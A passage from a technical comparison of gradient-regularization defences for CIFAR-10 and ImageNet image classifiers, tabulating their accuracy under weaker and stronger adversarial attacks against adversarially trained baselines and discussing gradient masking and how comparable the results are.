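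On the leaderboard, the LLR network ranks 69th with 52.84% accuracy under attack, a GradAlign network 80th with 43.93%, CURE 87th with 38.50% and JARN 97th with 0.26%. The leaderboard labels the CURE entry as a ResNet-18, but Croce and Hein list it as a WideResNet-28-10, which is consistent with the clean accuracy in the original CURE paper.

Much of LLR's 21-point deficit reflects differences in data and network size. The highest entry with no extra or synthetic images listed keeps 58.09% accuracy under attack, about five points more than LLR. The penalties also did not preserve clean accuracy unusually well. Compared with Bunzel's reference figures for ordinary networks of the same architecture, LLR loses about 9 points of clean accuracy and CURE about 13. The average loss on the leaderboard is 7.6 points, although that includes networks trained with extra data.

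### Three outcomes

The table lists the penalties that have been tested with both a weaker and a stronger attack. The weaker attack is PGD with 20 to 100 steps. The stronger one is AutoAttack, except for SOAR, which was tested with APGD on the targeted DLR loss, and the two softplus networks, which were tested with the multi-targeted attack of Qin and colleagues. The last column gives the accuracy of an adversarially trained network under the same strong attack. The Swin-B row is from Reznik and colleagues' test on ImageNet, and the other rows are for CIFAR-10.

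| Penalty | Network | $\epsilon$ | Weaker attack | Strongest attack | Loss in points | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JARN | WideResNet-34-10 | $8/255$ | 15.5% | 0.26% | 15.2 | 44.04% |
| SOAR | ResNet-10 | $8/255$ | 56.06% | 18.25% | 37.8 | 38.99% |
| Jacobian, weight 0.1 | ResNet-18 or WideResNet-28 | $8/255$ | 4.5% | 4.0% | 0.5 | 27.5% |
| Jacobian, weight 1 | ResNet-18 or WideResNet-28 | $8/255$ | 13.0% | 10.0% | 3.0 | 27.5% |
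| CURE | WideResNet-28-10 | $8/255$ | 41.4% | 38.50% | 2.9 | 44.04% |
| CURE, softplus | WideResNet-40-8 | $8/255$ | 49.41% | 45.51% | 3.9 | 49.79% |
| Gradient norm | PreActResNet-18 | $8/255$ | 46.66% | 39.60% | 7.1 | 42.05% |
| Gradient norm | Swin-B | $4/255$ | 55.6% | 53.1% | 2.5 | 57.7% |
| LLR, softplus | WideResNet-40-8 | $8/255$ | 56.44% | 52.81% | 3.6 | 49.79% |

JARN and SOAR lost most of their accuracy. SOAR's original score came largely from masked gradients, while JARN's came as much from a short attack as from masking.

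The Jacobian penalties gave real but small robustness. The loss column alone is not enough to tell good defences from bad ones. The Jacobian penalties lost few points under AutoAttack because their accuracy was already low under weaker attacks, while the softplus network that Qin and colleagues trained adversarially lost eight points between their weakest and strongest attacks and still kept almost half its accuracy.

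CURE and the gradient-norm penalty on the networks of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues gave substantial robustness that remained under the stronger attacks. They fell 2.5 to 5.5 points short of adversarial training.

LLR is the exception, because it beat the adversarially trained baseline by three points, but that lead depends on the choice of baseline. A WideResNet-34-20 on the leaderboard, from a 2020 paper on overfitting in adversarial training, keeps 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra data, slightly more than LLR. LLR also searches the ball around each data point at every training step, so we can infer little from its result about penalties computed only at the data point.

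Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalty is missing from the table because they reported only the combined result of their attacks. Its 41% accuracy at $8/255$ probably places it with CURE, though AutoAttack might lower that figure. GradAlign and ELLE are missing because they are added to FGSM training, which supplies much of the robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion checked GradAlign for masking. At $8/255$, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 3.0 points for GradAlign and 2.3 points for FGSM training with random starts, so the penalty added little masking, if any.

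### Where the rows are not comparable

Each row is best compared with its own adversarially trained baseline, though even these comparisons are imperfect. The baseline for the original CURE network has a different architecture, and the baseline for the Jacobian penalties had overfitted. Croce and Hein had to retrain the JARN network, so the two accuracies in that row come from separate training runs.

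Comparing one row with another is riskier. For instance, the gap of nearly 15 points between SOAR and the original CURE network under PGD reflects differences in network size, training and masking. Data can matter more than any of the penalties. Two adversarially trained PreActResNet-18 networks on the leaderboard keep 43.21% and 58.50% accuracy. The first used fast one-step training, and the second used 100 million synthetic images.

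Penalties differ less when everything else is equal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added the gradient-norm penalty, CURE and GradAlign separately to the same FGSM training. The three networks' accuracies under PGD were within one percentage point of each other at $8/255$, but not at $16/255$. Their clean accuracies at $8/255$ were 77.47%, 80.20% and 81.00%, respectively.
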